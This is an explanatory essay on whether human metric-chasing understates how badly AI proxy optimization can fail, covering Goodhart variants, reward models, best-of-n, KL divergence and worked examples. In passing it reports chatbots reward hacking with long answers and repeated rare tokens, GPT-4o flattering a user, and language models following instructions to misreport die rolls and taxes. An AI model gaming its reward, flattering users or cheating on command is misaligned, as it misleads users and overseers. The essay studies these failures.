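# Optimization strength and whether human metric-chasing understates how badly AI proxy optimization can fail

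## The claim that people are a poor guide to AI proxy failure

A proxy is a measurable stand-in for something harder to measure. Schools use test scores as a proxy for learning, universities use citation counts as a proxy for good research, and companies that train AI systems use a computed score as a proxy for a good answer. The true goal is what someone actually cares about, whether or not it can be measured. Once somebody works to raise a proxy, it tends to diverge from the true goal, a problem people and institutions have long faced. Whether their experience is a good guide to AI is an open question, because an AI system can pursue a score much harder than a person usually does.

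The human side of the comparison often resembles a story in Nguyen's *Value Capture* (2024) about a couple on a long European holiday with a relative of Nguyen's, who had looked forward to museums, operas and long dinners. The couple wore Fitbits, which count steps. They would not go to the opera because sitting all evening added too few steps, and they cancelled dinners when they had not yet met the day's target. Nguyen guesses that they never consciously decided that steps mattered more than art or friendship. The step count was clear and always in view, and they had no comparable number for art or friendship.

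Nguyen, a philosopher, calls this value capture. It happens when someone has values that are rich, subtle or still forming, their surroundings offer a simplified (often numerical) version of one of those values, and that version, unmodified, comes to dominate their reasoning in that part of life. An academic who sincerely professes a love of truth but judges every article by its citations is captured. Someone who aims for a step count for a few months, then asks whether they feel any healthier and drops the target if they don't, is not captured, because the target doesn't dominate their reasoning. Nguyen also grants that people who buy a Fitbit to make themselves walk more do seem to walk more.

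### How an AI system comes to pursue a score

The nearest AI counterpart to the couple is a chatbot that its developers train to earn a high score. Nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, so the developers estimate one. They show annotators two answers to the same prompt and ask which is better. From many such choices they fit a reward model, a second AI model that gives any answer a number. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in their survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, set out the usual way of tying the numbers to the choices:

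$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Here $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the two scores. Only the difference between them matters, so a score means nothing by itself. If the scores are equal, annotators should be equally likely to prefer A or B. If A leads by one point, they should prefer it about 73% of the time, and if it leads by two, about 88%.

Developers can optimize against this proxy in two main ways. In reinforcement learning, the chatbot produces answers, the reward model scores them, an algorithm adjusts the chatbot's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely, and the cycle repeats. Developers commonly subtract a penalty for moving too far from the base policy, which is the chatbot's behaviour before this stage, and they measure the movement with KL divergence. In best-of-n, the chatbot writes n answers to a prompt and the system keeps the one with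 the highest score, without changing the parameters. For mathematics and code, developers can replace the reward model with an automatic check on whether the answer is correct. This check removes much of the noise but covers only a narrow part of what makes an answer good.

Developers add the penalty because they expect optimization against the reward model to go wrong. A reward model learns from annotators' choices among the answers they saw. It can predict those choices well and still badly overrate an odd answer that none of them saw, and optimizing for high scores tends to lead to such overrated answers. Liu and colleagues point out that a larger n can make this worse, since more samples mean more chances of drawing an answer that the reward model scores too highly.

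Lambert (2025), in a textbook also called *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives examples of the results. Some chatbots learned to write long, confident answers that were no more helpful than before. Others repeated rare tokens (fragments of text) because a quirk of the reward model gave them high scores. The long answers are a recognisable human vice, but the repeated tokens have no parallel in Nguyen's story, where John and Shelley raised their step counts by walking and not, as far as Nguyen relates, by shaking their wrists.

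### Goodhart's law and its four variants

Such failures are examples of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart. Writing about British monetary policy in 1975, Goodhart observed that a pattern in the data is liable to break down "once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". A later, better-known wording is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." This makes it sound as if a measure fails as soon as anyone adopts it as a target, but Goodhart's own wording refers to pressure, which can vary in strength.

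Several different mechanisms are called Goodhart's law. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four, expanding a list Garrabrant drew up in 2017.

Regressional Goodhart is the simplest kind, and no choice of measure avoids it entirely. Anyone who selects for a high proxy also selects for whatever error the proxy contains. An employer who hires the applicant with the best interview score gets someone who is able but was also lucky on the day. Suppose the score is ability plus luck, which are independent and follow bell curves of the same width. An applicant who scores ten points above average is then, on average, five points above average in ability. The employer will be a little disappointed but was still right to choose the top score, because higher scores still predict higher ability. An applicant who scores twenty points above average is, on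 average, ten points above average in ability.

Causal Goodhart occurs when someone raises the proxy in a way that does not advance the goal. For example, a teacher who alters the marks in the register raises every pupil's score without teaching them anything.

In extremal Goodhart, the proxy and the goal are related differently at extreme values than at ordinary ones. More walking usually goes with better health, but not for someone who keeps chasing steps on injured knees. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish two ways this can happen. The measure may be only an approximation, and terms too small to notice in the observed range may become large outside it. The relationship itself may also change past a threshold, as in one of their examples, where a gauge under-reads in winds stronger than it was designed for.

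Adversarial Goodhart requires an agent that exploits the gap between the proxy and the goal for its own aim. The standard example is a story from colonial India that may not be true. In the story, British authorities offered a reward for dead cobras, and some people bred cobras to kill for the reward.

Manheim and Garrabrant hold that the importance of all these effects depends on how much power goes into optimizing the proxy, and they conclude that the problem is especially serious for AI. But the four effects should not depend on that power equally. It should matter most for extremal and adversarial failure. Extremal failure can be absent at low pressure, because a weak optimizer never reaches the values at which the relationship changes. Adversarial failure depends on how hard and how skillfully somebody looks for the gap. The regressional shortfall also grows with pressure, but predictably,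 from five points to ten in the employer's case. For causal failure, the effect of pressure varies. Altering one mark in a register takes hardly any effort and completely breaks the link for that pupil. A few windmills in a windy place, however, barely disturb the wind, while a great many can slow it enough to spoil the forecast that justified building them.

### The argument

The case for treating people as a poor guide can now be set down as premises and a conclusion:

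1. The divergence between a proxy and its goal depends on how hard something pushes on the proxy, and it grows as the push grows.
2. Captured people push on their metrics weakly.
3. AI training and search can push much harder.
4. So the human cases understate how badly AI optimization of a proxy can fail.

The step to the conclusion assumes that the proxies are about equally good. If a reward model tracked good answers far more closely than a step count tracks health, optimizing much harder for it could still do less damage. The step also assumes that "the human cases" are individuals like John and Shelley. The second premise does not cover companies and governments, which also chase metrics, sometimes ruthlessly.

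Even for individuals, the second premise is less obvious than it looks. By Nguyen's definition, the metric dominates a captured person's reasoning, and a footnote adds that such a person can be wholehearted, energized and motivated, like a capitalist fully committed to making money. Such a person pursues the metric hard, at least in the sense of caring about it a lot. The premise is more plausible if pushing hard means searching widely. Someone can want steps more than anything and still consider only a handful of ways to get them, limited by their body and the hours in a day. Best-of-n with n set to 1,000 compares a thousand answers to every prompt, and the breadth of that search doesn't depend on whether the chatbot is motivated.

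There is also disagreement about what goes wrong in the human cases. Nguyen's main complaint is that metrics fit individuals poorly. Institutions design them to work at scale and across many contexts, so a person who adopts one unaltered gives up values that they could have adjusted to their own temperament and circumstances. That harm starts when the person adopts the metric, however gently they pursue it. Neth (2026), in *Against Proxy Optimization*, argues instead that value capture is often bad because of maximizing. Under certain mathematical conditions, pushing a proxy far enough eventually lowers the true goal. Neth concludes that "Using proxies might be okay if you don't optimize too hard." Bad fit alone gives no reason to expect AI to do worse than people, so the argument about AI depends on something like Neth's account, in which the harm comes from optimizing too hard, because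 a machine can optimize harder than a person.

One might object that proxy failure is the same phenomenon everywhere, so human cases must be informative about AI. *Dead Rats, Dopamine, Performance Metrics, and Peacock Tails* (John, Caldwell and colleagues, 2024) comes close to making this objection. It opens with the French officials in Hanoi who paid a reward for every dead rat in 1902, and it treats proxy failure as an inherent risk of goal-oriented systems in neuroscience, economics and ecology. If this is right, human cases are a good source of hypotheses about how AI might fail. They could still mislead us about severity, because the same mechanism can do very little harm under weak optimization and a great deal under strong optimization.

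### Larger failures, or a change of sign

"Understate" in the conclusion covers two different claims. One is that AI failures are larger versions of human ones, so an AI system with a target as narrow as the couple's would sacrifice more than the operas they missed. The other is that a proxy that does people good on balance becomes harmful when an AI system optimizes it.

An invented example shows how much turns on the difference. Let the benefit of walking $x$ thousand steps a day be $10x - x^2/2$. At two thousand steps the benefit is 18, and at six thousand it is 42. Someone who has seen only that range, and who draws a straight line through it, will predict a benefit of 186 at thirty thousand steps. The formula gives −150. The benefit peaks at ten thousand steps and is back to zero at twenty thousand. (Careful data from the low range would show the line already bending, which is one reason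 not to write off human evidence altogether.)

Neth draws a curve of this shape, in which the proxy keeps rising while the true goal rises, peaks and then falls. His example is an academic department that maximizes its publication count. At first the department does more good research, but later its members publish many variations on the same paper. Lambert describes the same shape in chatbot training, where the training reward keeps climbing while the quality of the answers peaks and then declines. Researchers call this decline overoptimization.

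The claim about size is much easier to support than the claim about sign. For failures to be larger, the gap between proxy and goal only has to widen, and regressional error is enough to widen it. For the sign to flip, the true goal has to fall while the proxy rises. Bell-curve error like that in the interview example never causes this, because every extra point of score still brings half a point of ability. A flip requires some other mechanism, most likely an extremal or adversarial one. Showing that AI systems fall further short of their scores than people do would therefore support the claim about size but not the claim about sign.

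A success like the Fitbit's also has different implications under the two claims. If AI failures are only larger, the fact that step counters get people walking is mild encouragement to use proxies with AI, but to expect worse results. If stronger optimization can turn a proxy's benefit into harm, a good record with people is no evidence that a strong optimizer can use the proxy safely.

### Strength and scale

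Neth gives two reasons why proxy failure matters more for AI than for people. First, developers often train AI systems with a lot of optimization pressure, which makes failure more likely, and the pressure will probably increase if they keep adding computing power. Second, companies may deploy an AI system worldwide, where its failures do far more harm than a single person's. Neth makes both points briefly and does not try to measure the pressure or the harm.

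Strength and scale are separate reasons, and only strength, the reason about training pressure, belongs to the argument above. Strength is how far a process pushes the score in any one decision, and therefore which option it picks. Scale is how many decisions it makes. A researcher who runs best-of-n with an enormous n on a single prompt applies great strength at tiny scale. A process can also apply little strength at large scale. In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o, one of OpenAI's chatbot models, made it extremely sycophantic. Lambert cites its reply to a user who reported feeling like both "god" and a "prophet", which was "That's incredibly powerful." A flattering friend might have said much the same, but only to one person, whereas the update changed how the model behaved for a great many users.

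Scale alone multiplies the effect of pursuing a proxy. If pursuing it gently helps one user a little, doing the same for a million users produces a large total benefit. That benefit becomes a harm only if the optimization is stronger or if the proxy's relation to its goal changes when everyone uses it at once. The windmills are an example of the second case, since building many of them can reduce the wind even if no single one is built more aggressively.

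## How optimization strength is measured

One way to put a number on the strength of a push is to ask how often an undirected choice would do equally well. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, built a measure on that question. It needs a ranking of the possible outcomes and a baseline, meaning the probability of each outcome when nothing steers towards the top of the ranking. Take the outcome that occurred, add up the baseline probabilities of every outcome at least as good, and take the negative logarithm to base 2:

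$$\text{bits} = -\log_2 P(\text{an outcome at least this good, by chance})$$

Each halving of the probability that a random outcome would be at least as good adds one bit of optimization. Getting the second best of eight equally likely outcomes therefore takes two bits, because two of the eight are at least that good. Best-of-10 typically lands in about the top tenth of what the base policy produces, so it counts as roughly 3.3 bits. Each tenfold increase in the number of options adds another 3.3 bits, so best-of-10,000 counts as roughly 13.3.

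When a process optimizes a proxy, bits measure how strongly it selects for outcomes the proxy ranks highly, not how much it improves the true goal. Choosing the best of 10,000 outputs with a reward model that assigns random scores is still 13.3 bits of optimization, even though the chosen output is, on average, no better by the true goal than one picked at random.

Measured optimization strength also depends heavily on the baseline. Any readable sentence from a chatbot is extremely improbable compared with random typing, so AI researchers compare the optimized chatbot with the base policy instead. For a person, the natural baseline is what they would have done without the metric. A comment on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), a review of proposed measures, gives the example of getting a taco, which is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert even though the taco is the same. Comparing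 a person with an AI system means little unless their baselines are similar.

Another limitation is that bits depend only on the order of the outcomes. The second best of three outcomes gets the same number of bits whether it is nearly as good as the best or barely better than the worst. The review describes attempts to include the size of these differences in the measure, but adding a terrible outcome that had no chance of happening changed the value of one candidate. A follow-up, *Optimisation Measures* (2023), presents evidence against the existence of a general measure of optimization like the one Claude Shannon found for information.

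### KL divergence and best-of-n

In AI training the usual yardstick is KL divergence, which compares the optimized system's probabilities, $q$, with the base policy's, $p$:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, p) = \sum_y q(y) \log \frac{q(y)}{p(y)}$$

The KL divergence is the average logarithm of the factor by which optimization has made each answer more or less likely, taken over the answers the optimized system actually gives. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, which is 1.44 bits. If the base policy gives two answers equally often and the optimized system always gives the first, the KL divergence is log 2, which is 0.69 nats or exactly one bit.

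KL divergence and Yudkowsky's bits are close relatives. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* (2022) points out that if a system keeps sampling until an answer falls in some chosen set, the KL divergence is simply minus the logarithm of that set's probability under the base policy. Sampling until an answer lands in the top tenth therefore takes 2.3 nats, or 3.3 bits. Best-of-10 moves the distribution a little less than that. About 35% of the time, none of the ten answers is in the top tenth, and the system keeps a worse one. The standard formula is

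$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

which gives 1.4 nats at $n = 10$ and 8.2 at $n = 10{,}000$.

The derivation replaces each answer's score with its rank $u$, which runs from 0 for the worst answer to 1 for the best. Under the base policy, $u$ is equally likely to fall anywhere in that range. The best of $n$ answers ranks below $u$ only if all $n$ do, which has probability $u^n$, so the density of its rank is $nu^{n-1}$. That density is also the factor by which best-of-n changes the probability of an answer at rank $u$. Its logarithm is $\log n + (n-1)\log u$. Since $\log u$ averages $-1/n$ for the best answer, the logarithm averages $\log n - (n-1)/n$. This is the formula, and it doesn't depend on the reward model's quality.

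*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that the formula, which researchers had long treated as exact, is only an upper bound. Its counterexample is a system with two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. Selection can at most give the better output every time, so the true KL divergence never exceeds 0.69 nats, however large $n$ becomes. The formula gives 8.2 nats at $n = 10{,}000$ and keeps growing with $n$. It works well when each possible answer is so improbable that the same one is unlikely to appear twice among the $n$ samples. That is a reasonable assumption for paragraph-length answers, but not for yes-or-no answers.

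Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) prove in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* that if the values of the options follow a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$, a KL divergence of $K$ nats can raise the average by at most $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. With $\sigma = 1$, the limit for best-of-n is 1.67 at $n = 10$ and 4.05 at $n = 10{,}000$, and its actual average gains are close to this, at 1.54 and 3.85. On a bell curve, then, searching a thousand times as many options raises the average gain by only about 2.3 standard deviations.

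### Why equal KL need not mean equal pressure

KL divergence counts every change in behaviour, whether or not it affects the score. Suppose a chatbot opens one answer in a thousand with "Certainly", and training makes it open every answer that way but changes nothing else. The KL divergence is log 1,000, or 6.9 nats, which is more than that of best-of-1,000 sampling. If the reward model scores answers the same with or without the word, the change has no effect on the score. Raising the frequency of one particular bad answer from 1% to 50%, however, produces a KL divergence of only 1.6 nats.

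In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) optimized chatbots against the same reward models by best-of-n and by reinforcement learning, and found that reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence for the same amount of optimization. They explain that best-of-n searches close to the base policy, so its KL divergence grows roughly with the logarithm of $n$, the number of responses sampled. Each step of reinforcement learning starts from the policy that the last step produced, and without a penalty the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. They conclude that KL divergence gives clean trends within one method but should not be used to compare the amount of optimization between methods.

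Lambert notes that researchers watch KL divergence during training partly because a very large value can be a sign of a bug.

Gao and colleagues suggest the proxy score as another measure of optimization strength, and on that scale the two methods looked much more alike. This works when both methods pursue the same score, but not for comparing a step count with a reward model's output, because the two have no common unit.

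### What strength consists of

It is more useful to split strength into parts than to look for one number that covers all of it. Four matter here.

The most obvious measure of optimization strength is the number of options tried, which is the $n$ in best-of-n. Another is the range of options the process can reach, which may be narrow even when it tries many options, because they can all be alike. Best-of-n can only select an answer that the base policy might have written, however large $n$ is, whereas reinforcement learning can reach answers that the base policy would almost never produce, because each round builds on the last.

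Persistence is how long the process keeps going after the easy gains run out. Someone who stops at 10,000 steps is less persistent than someone who raises the target every week, even if both try the same things on the first day. A training run doesn't stop at a good-enough score unless its developers build in a stopping point.

The last part is the weight of the score against everything else. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, use the term "optimization pressure" for this part alone. Their agent chooses its behaviour to maximize

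$$\lambda \times (\text{expected proxy score}) - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\text{chosen behaviour} \,\|\, \text{baseline})$$

and $\lambda$ is the pressure. At $\lambda = 0$ the agent stays at the baseline. Otherwise an option that scores one point higher than another gains on it by a factor of $e^\lambda$, which is 2.7 when $\lambda = 1$ and 20 when $\lambda = 3$. They also prove that a suitable proxy, at a low enough $\lambda$, can beat the baseline even when it carries very little information about the true goal.

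The penalty in that formula is a poor model of a person's other motives, though, because it pulls the agent back towards its old behaviour, whatever that was. Love of opera is more than attachment to habit, and someone who finds a trick shameful will refuse it even if it differs little from what they normally do.

Yudkowsky's measure in bits does not separate these parts. It measures how improbable the result is, and a commenter on his post objected that it leaves out the number of trials. A person who thinks of an excellent plan at once gets the same score as a program that finds an equally good one by chance on its ten-thousandth attempt. The measure works for describing what a process achieved, but it is little help in predicting which options a longer search would find.

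### Pressure from training and pressure at work

Training optimizes an AI system, and the finished system may then optimize something itself. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) calls the training process the base optimizer, and calls a model it produces a mesa-optimizer if that model runs its own search for good outputs. Their objectives can differ because the training process keeps whatever did well in training and never installs the developers' objective directly.

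*Beren's "Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimisation"* contrasts direct optimization, in which a system searches for the best response when it answers, with amortised optimization, in which it runs a function that training has already fixed and need not search at all. These are the ends of a spectrum, and people, like sophisticated AI systems, do some of both. A chatbot that learned to repeat rare tokens because the reward model scored them highly can do so without searching, because all the optimization pressure was applied in training. A coding agent that rewrites a program forty times until it passes a set of tests applies pressure as it works, and its proxy is the tests, which may have played no part in its training. Best-of-n also applies pressure at the time of answering, although the search happens outside the model. A KL figure from a training run doesn't measure any of this later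 search, so a lightly trained system can still optimize a proxy strongly if it is allowed many attempts.

*Selection vs Control* (Demski, 2019) distinguishes processes that generate many options and keep one from processes that steer along a single path. Best-of-n is the first kind, and one can compare its choice with a random draw from the same options. Demski's example of the second kind is a heat-seeking missile, which flies only one course. Measuring how small a target it hit requires imagining the other courses it might have flown, and there is no set list of those. Pressure at work is often this second kind, which is harder to measure. The distinction is not always clean, since a chess program steers through one game but searches many possible moves before making each one.

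People mostly respond to a metric by steering. John and Shelley had one holiday, so any number of bits assigned to them would depend on which other holidays one imagined. This makes it hard to put people and AI systems on a common scale, whichever formula is used.

### A worked example: one exploit in 10,000

An example with invented numbers shows how much the number of options can matter. An exploit is an option that scores very high on the proxy metric but is bad by the true goal. In this example, one option in 10,000 is an exploit, with a metric of 10 and a true value of −10. Every other option has a metric equal to its true value, which is drawn from a standard normal distribution (a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1). A chooser draws $n$ options at random and takes the one with the highest metric.

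An ordinary option essentially never reaches a metric of 10, so the chooser takes an exploit whenever there is one. The chance of that is $p = 1 - 0.9999^n$. Otherwise the chooser gets the best of $n$ ordinary options, whose average value is $m_n$. The expected true value is therefore

$$(1-p)\,m_n - 10p$$

| Options tried ($n$) | Chance of an exploit | Average best ordinary option ($m_n$) | Average metric of the choice | Expected true value |
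|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% | 1.54 | 1.55 | 1.53 |
| 100 | 1.0% | 2.51 | 2.58 | 2.38 |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 3.24 | 3.88 | 1.98 |
| 10,000 | 63.2% | 3.85 | 7.74 | −4.90 |
| 100,000 | over 99.9% | 4.38 | 10.00 | about −10 |

The metric keeps rising as the chooser tries more options, but the true value peaks at about 2.5, when the chooser tries roughly 250. By about 3,000 options, the chooser does no better than picking at random, and beyond that it does worse.

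Small samples rarely reveal this. A study of 50 people who each try ten options covers 500 options and has only a 5% chance of including any exploit. If it includes none, the metric matches true value perfectly within the study, and participants do well by following it. Even across all options, including exploits, the correlation between metric and value is 0.98.

In a much larger human record, with a million people who try ten options each, about a thousand would end up with an exploit. The average result across all million people would still be 1.53, but anyone who collected the disasters would have plenty to study. The example is therefore stronger evidence against relying on small studies and averages than against relying on human experience as a whole.

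Suppose that a chooser who wants a high score, but is not willing to do just anything for it, recognises three in four exploits on sight, refuses them, and takes the next-best option. Only one option in 40,000 is then a dangerous exploit. At $n = 10{,}000$, the chance of taking one falls from 63% to 22%, and the expected true value rises from −4.90 to about 0.79. This protection doesn't last if the search keeps growing. At 100,000 options, the same chooser's expected true value is about −8.8.

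The example also quantifies the problem with KL divergence. If the agent uses the formula from Marklund and colleagues with $\lambda = 1$ instead of best-of-n, it moves 4.8 nats from the baseline and picks an exploit 57% of the time. Best-of-n moves the same distance at about $n = 330$, where it picks an exploit 3% of the time. KL divergence can mislead in either direction, since the weighted agent does far more damage per nat than best-of-n in this example, whereas Gao and colleagues found that real reinforcement learning did less.

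These results depend on the invented numbers, especially how common and how harmful the exploits are. If only one option in a million were an exploit, a chooser with 10,000 options would average 3.71, and exploits would be a minor concern. If exploits were worthless rather than harmful, with a true value of 0, the result at 10,000 options would be 1.42. It would fall towards zero as the number of options grew, but never become worse than a random pick. The example also assumes that people and machines draw from the same pool of options and that the chooser finds exploits only by chance. A process that searched for exploits could find one in far fewer than 10,000 tries.

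## How hard people push on a metric, and how AI compares on the same task

The argument's second premise is that captured people push on their metrics weakly. Researchers have mostly not tested this on people who fit Nguyen's definition of capture, but they have measured how much people lie for money when nobody can catch them, how much further people walk when they wear a step counter, and how often teachers alter pupils' answers to raise test scores.

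The lying experiments use a simple game. A participant rolls a die in private, reports the number and receives money in proportion to it. Nobody else sees the roll, so anyone who cares only about money should report a six every time. Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond (2019), in *Preferences for Truth-telling*, pooled 90 studies of this kind, some of which used coins or draws from an urn instead of dice. The studies covered 44,390 people in 47 countries. To compare them, the three economists converted each payoff $\pi$ above the honest average into a score:

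$$r = \frac{\pi - \bar\pi}{\pi_{\max} - \bar\pi}$$

Here $\bar\pi$ is the average payoff from honest reports and $\pi_{\max}$ is the highest possible payoff. A similar formula covers payoffs below the honest average, so the score runs from −1 to 1. An honest group averages 0, and a group that always reports the best outcome averages 1. The actual average was 0.234. For a die that pays the number reported, that means an average report of about 4.1, compared with 3.5 if everyone were honest and 6 if everyone reported the best outcome. People passed up about three-quarters of what they could have gained by lying.

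Neither small stakes nor lack of practice explains this restraint. The most a participant could gain by lying ranged from a few cents to 50 dollars, and the average score hardly changed across that range. Participants who played repeatedly gave lower reports.

The exploit in this game is obvious, so the result measures only one part of optimization strength, how much weight people give the score against everything else, and not how widely they search. The average also hides differences between people. Nobody can tell which participants lied, but the average limits how many could have lied as much as possible. If nobody reports less than they rolled, at most 23% of participants can be people who would claim the top outcome whatever they rolled, because that many would bring the average to 0.23 by themselves. The real share must be lower, because many people told partial lies. In almost all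 the experiments with six-sided dice, participants reported the second-highest outcome more than one time in six.

Step counters come closer to Nguyen's subject. Across 39 systematic reviews with about 164,000 participants, activity trackers added roughly 1,800 steps a day and raised physical activity by 0.3 to 0.6 standard deviations. Picking the better of two random draws from a bell curve gains 0.56 standard deviations on average, so the average tracker's effect is about as large as best-of-2's, or smaller. A gain of 0.3 to 0.6 requires a KL divergence of only 0.05 to 0.18 nats under the bell-curve limit that Aouad and colleagues proved, compared with 1.4 for best-of-10.

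The conversion is rough. The standard deviation measures differences between people, whereas the ideal baseline would be the range of days one person might have had. The average also includes people who soon ignored the device, and someone captured by the metric would presumably walk more. Still, best-of-1,000 gains 3.24 standard deviations, and these problems would have to be very large to explain the gap between that and the average gain from the device. Weight fell by about a kilogram, while effects on blood pressure, cholesterol and quality of life were typically small and often not statistically significant.

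Teachers can face much stronger incentives than someone with a new tracker. Jacob and Levitt (2003), in *Rotten Apples*, looked for staff in Chicago's public schools who had changed pupils' answers on standardized tests. Their algorithm combined unexpected swings in a classroom's scores with suspicious patterns of answers, such as the same run of answers on many pupils' sheets. They estimated that serious cheating occurred in at least 4 to 5% of elementary classrooms each year. This is a minimum because the algorithm could easily miss a teacher who changed a few scattered answers.

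Jacob and Levitt also found that fairly minor changes in incentives strongly affected the amount of cheating, whereas a 500-fold increase in stakes made almost no difference in the die game. This may be because teachers whose classes fall below a threshold may lose something that matters far more than 50 dollars, and may also believe that a higher mark helps the child. Most people's restraint in the laboratory therefore does not guarantee that they will show restraint at work.

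### Why people stop short

Herbert Simon, an economist and psychologist, argued in the 1950s that people seldom look for the best option. They decide what would be good enough, examine options one at a time and take the first that qualifies. Simon called this satisficing.

Satisficing can protect people from exploits even when they have a great many options. Take the invented pool described earlier, in which one option in 10,000 is an exploit and a chooser who takes the best of 10,000 averages −4.90. Suppose that a satisficer instead draws options until one has a metric above some bar $b$. The chance that this option is an exploit is

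$$\frac{0.0001}{0.0001 + 0.9999 \times P(Z > b)}$$

where $P(Z > b)$ is the chance that an ordinary option clears the bar.

| Bar ($b$) | Options examined, on average | Chance of an exploit | Expected true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 0.06% | 1.52 |
| 2 | 44 | 0.4% | 2.32 |
| 3 | 690 | 6.9% | 2.37 |
| 4 | 7,595 | 76% | −6.58 |

The satisficer's average does not depend on the number of options. With a bar of 2, it is 2.32 whether there are ten thousand options or ten billion. With a bar of 4, hardly any ordinary option qualifies, so most of the options that do are exploits. Satisficing therefore protects against exploits only while the bar stays modest, and Simon expected people to raise the bar when good options are easy to find and lower it when they are hard to find.

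Competing motives hold people back too. A thousand extra steps take about ten minutes, which a walker could spend on work, sleep or friends. Capture removes only some of this resistance because it takes over just one part of a person's life. An academic captured by citation counts may still refuse to invent data or to miss a child's birthday for a deadline.

People can also become satiated, getting less and less from each additional amount of something. This weakens their desire for more, unlike satisficing, which ends the search. Fatigue and sore knees weaken a walker's desire for more steps, but they also give a crude second measure of health, the true goal, at the high step counts where more walking begins to do harm. A chatbot in training gets no such warning unless its developers provide one. People don't always get one either, since having too many citations or followers causes no physical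 pain.

Of the possible sources of restraint, norms and shame have the best evidence. Abeler and colleagues ran experiments with more than 1,600 people to find out why participants in the reporting game lie so little. In one, a computer made the random draw, so the experimenters could later see the true result. Over-reporting fell, even though a double-blind procedure protected participants from any consequences. In another, the experimenters raised the chance of drawing the high-paying outcome from 10% to 60%, and the share of people who lied upwards rose by almost 30 percentage points. A high report looks less suspicious when high draws are common. Changing what participants believed about other people's reports had no significant effect.

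They conclude that people want both to be honest and to be seen as honest. The wish to appear honest offers less protection when cheating looks like ordinary success. This is a serious weakness for metrics, because a good exploit looks just like a good score.

Limited ingenuity is harder to study, because a trick that nobody thinks of leaves no record and a clever one may escape detection. The die game cannot measure it, and answer-sheet tampering takes too little imagination to reveal much about it. Limited ingenuity probably restrains individuals more than populations, since one inventive person can teach everyone else. For example, in 2015 the artists Tega Brain and Surya Mattu published *Unfit Bits*, instructions for faking exercise by attaching a fitness tracker to a metronome, a power drill or a bicycle wheel.

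People usually have some idea of what a metric is for. Someone whose doctor tells them to walk 10,000 steps knows the goal is exercise, which attaching a step counter to a metronome would not achieve. A standard learning algorithm, by contrast, receives the number without the purpose behind it.

### People who go to extremes

All these restraints can fail. David Sedaris describes his own case in "Stepping Out", a 2014 essay in *The New Yorker*. He began with the usual target of 10,000 steps a day, kept raising it and eventually reached 60,000, or about 25 miles. When his Fitbit stopped working, walking felt pointless without a step count, and he ordered a replacement within hours. Sedaris is a humorist and may exaggerate, but the local council did name a rubbish truck after him for picking up litter on his walks.

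Sedaris shows that optimization can be strong in some ways and weak in others. He was extremely persistent and gave the step count enormous weight, but he searched very little for better ways to raise it. He used the same method at 60,000 steps as at 10,000. The pursuit mostly took up his time, and it left the roads of West Sussex cleaner.

Strava, an exercise app, ranks cyclists by their fastest time on a stretch of road. Kim Flint, a cyclist, died on a descent in Berkeley, California, in 2010. His family sued Strava, alleging that he had been trying to win back a record he had lost on the app, and a judge dismissed the suit. A leaderboard removes much of the protection that satisficing gives, because the target is the fastest time anyone has recorded, and each new record makes it harder to reach.

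Such cases get noticed because they are extreme, so they don't show how common extreme pursuit is. The Chicago estimate and the 23% ceiling from the die game are better guides, and both allow for a substantial minority who pursue a metric that hard. "Captured people push weakly" therefore describes the average person under ordinary incentives, but it is false of people in general. A large human record will include some who pushed very hard.

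### When people and language models receive the same instruction to cheat

*Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to a direct comparison. The researchers asked 390 people to write instructions for someone else who would report ten die rolls on their behalf. Some asked for honest reports and others asked for a six every time. Another 975 people then received the instructions and either followed or refused them, with a financial incentive to comply. The researchers also gave instructions to language models. A second set of experiments replaced the die with a tax return, in which participants earned money, declared some or all of it, and paid 35% of the declared amount to the Red Cross.

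People and models nearly always obeyed requests for honesty. People complied with only about 25 to 40% of requests for full cheating, although refusing cost them money. The models complied with about 60% of these requests in the tax game and about 95% in the die game. In a test of four models on the die game, Llama 3.3 complied 79% of the time, and GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each complied 98% of the time.

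In the tax task, 35% of people told to declare no income declared all of it, and the models did the same in 35% of their returns. Another 39% of people declared part of their income and 26% declared none, while the models declared part in 4% of returns and none in 61%. Partial cheating, which was also common in the die game, was rare among the models here. Because partial cheating limits the damage when the instruction or the metric is bad, its near absence matters as much as the higher rate of compliance.

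But this experiment probably does not measure how hard a model pursues a score. Developers train chatbots to follow instructions, whereas the human participants had no such training and had to consider their consciences and reputations. The models also cheated much less when the researchers ended the request with a sentence forbidding misreporting under any circumstances, which looks more like obedience than a drive for profit. The models are several generations old as of late 2026, and in the die game the three newer ones were harder to dissuade from cheating than GPT-4.

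Köbis and colleagues also tested how honest people are when a machine does the reporting for them. In two experiments, with 597 and 801 participants, about 95% of those who reported die rolls themselves were honest. The rolls appeared on a screen, which tends to make people more honest than a private roll does. Honesty fell to about 75% when people wrote explicit rules for a simple program, to about 50% when they chose example data to train it, and to about 15% when they turned a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit".

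Part of the fall in honesty with the dial may come from how the researchers scored the answers. Only one of the dial's seven settings counted as honest, so people who turned it at random would have been honest about 14% of the time. But the drop to 75% among people who wrote explicit rules is hard to attribute to chance, because writing a dishonest rule takes some deliberate effort. People seem to show restraint partly because they are performing the act themselves. If so, a person's good record with a metric overstates how carefully they will choose an objective for a machine to pursue for them.

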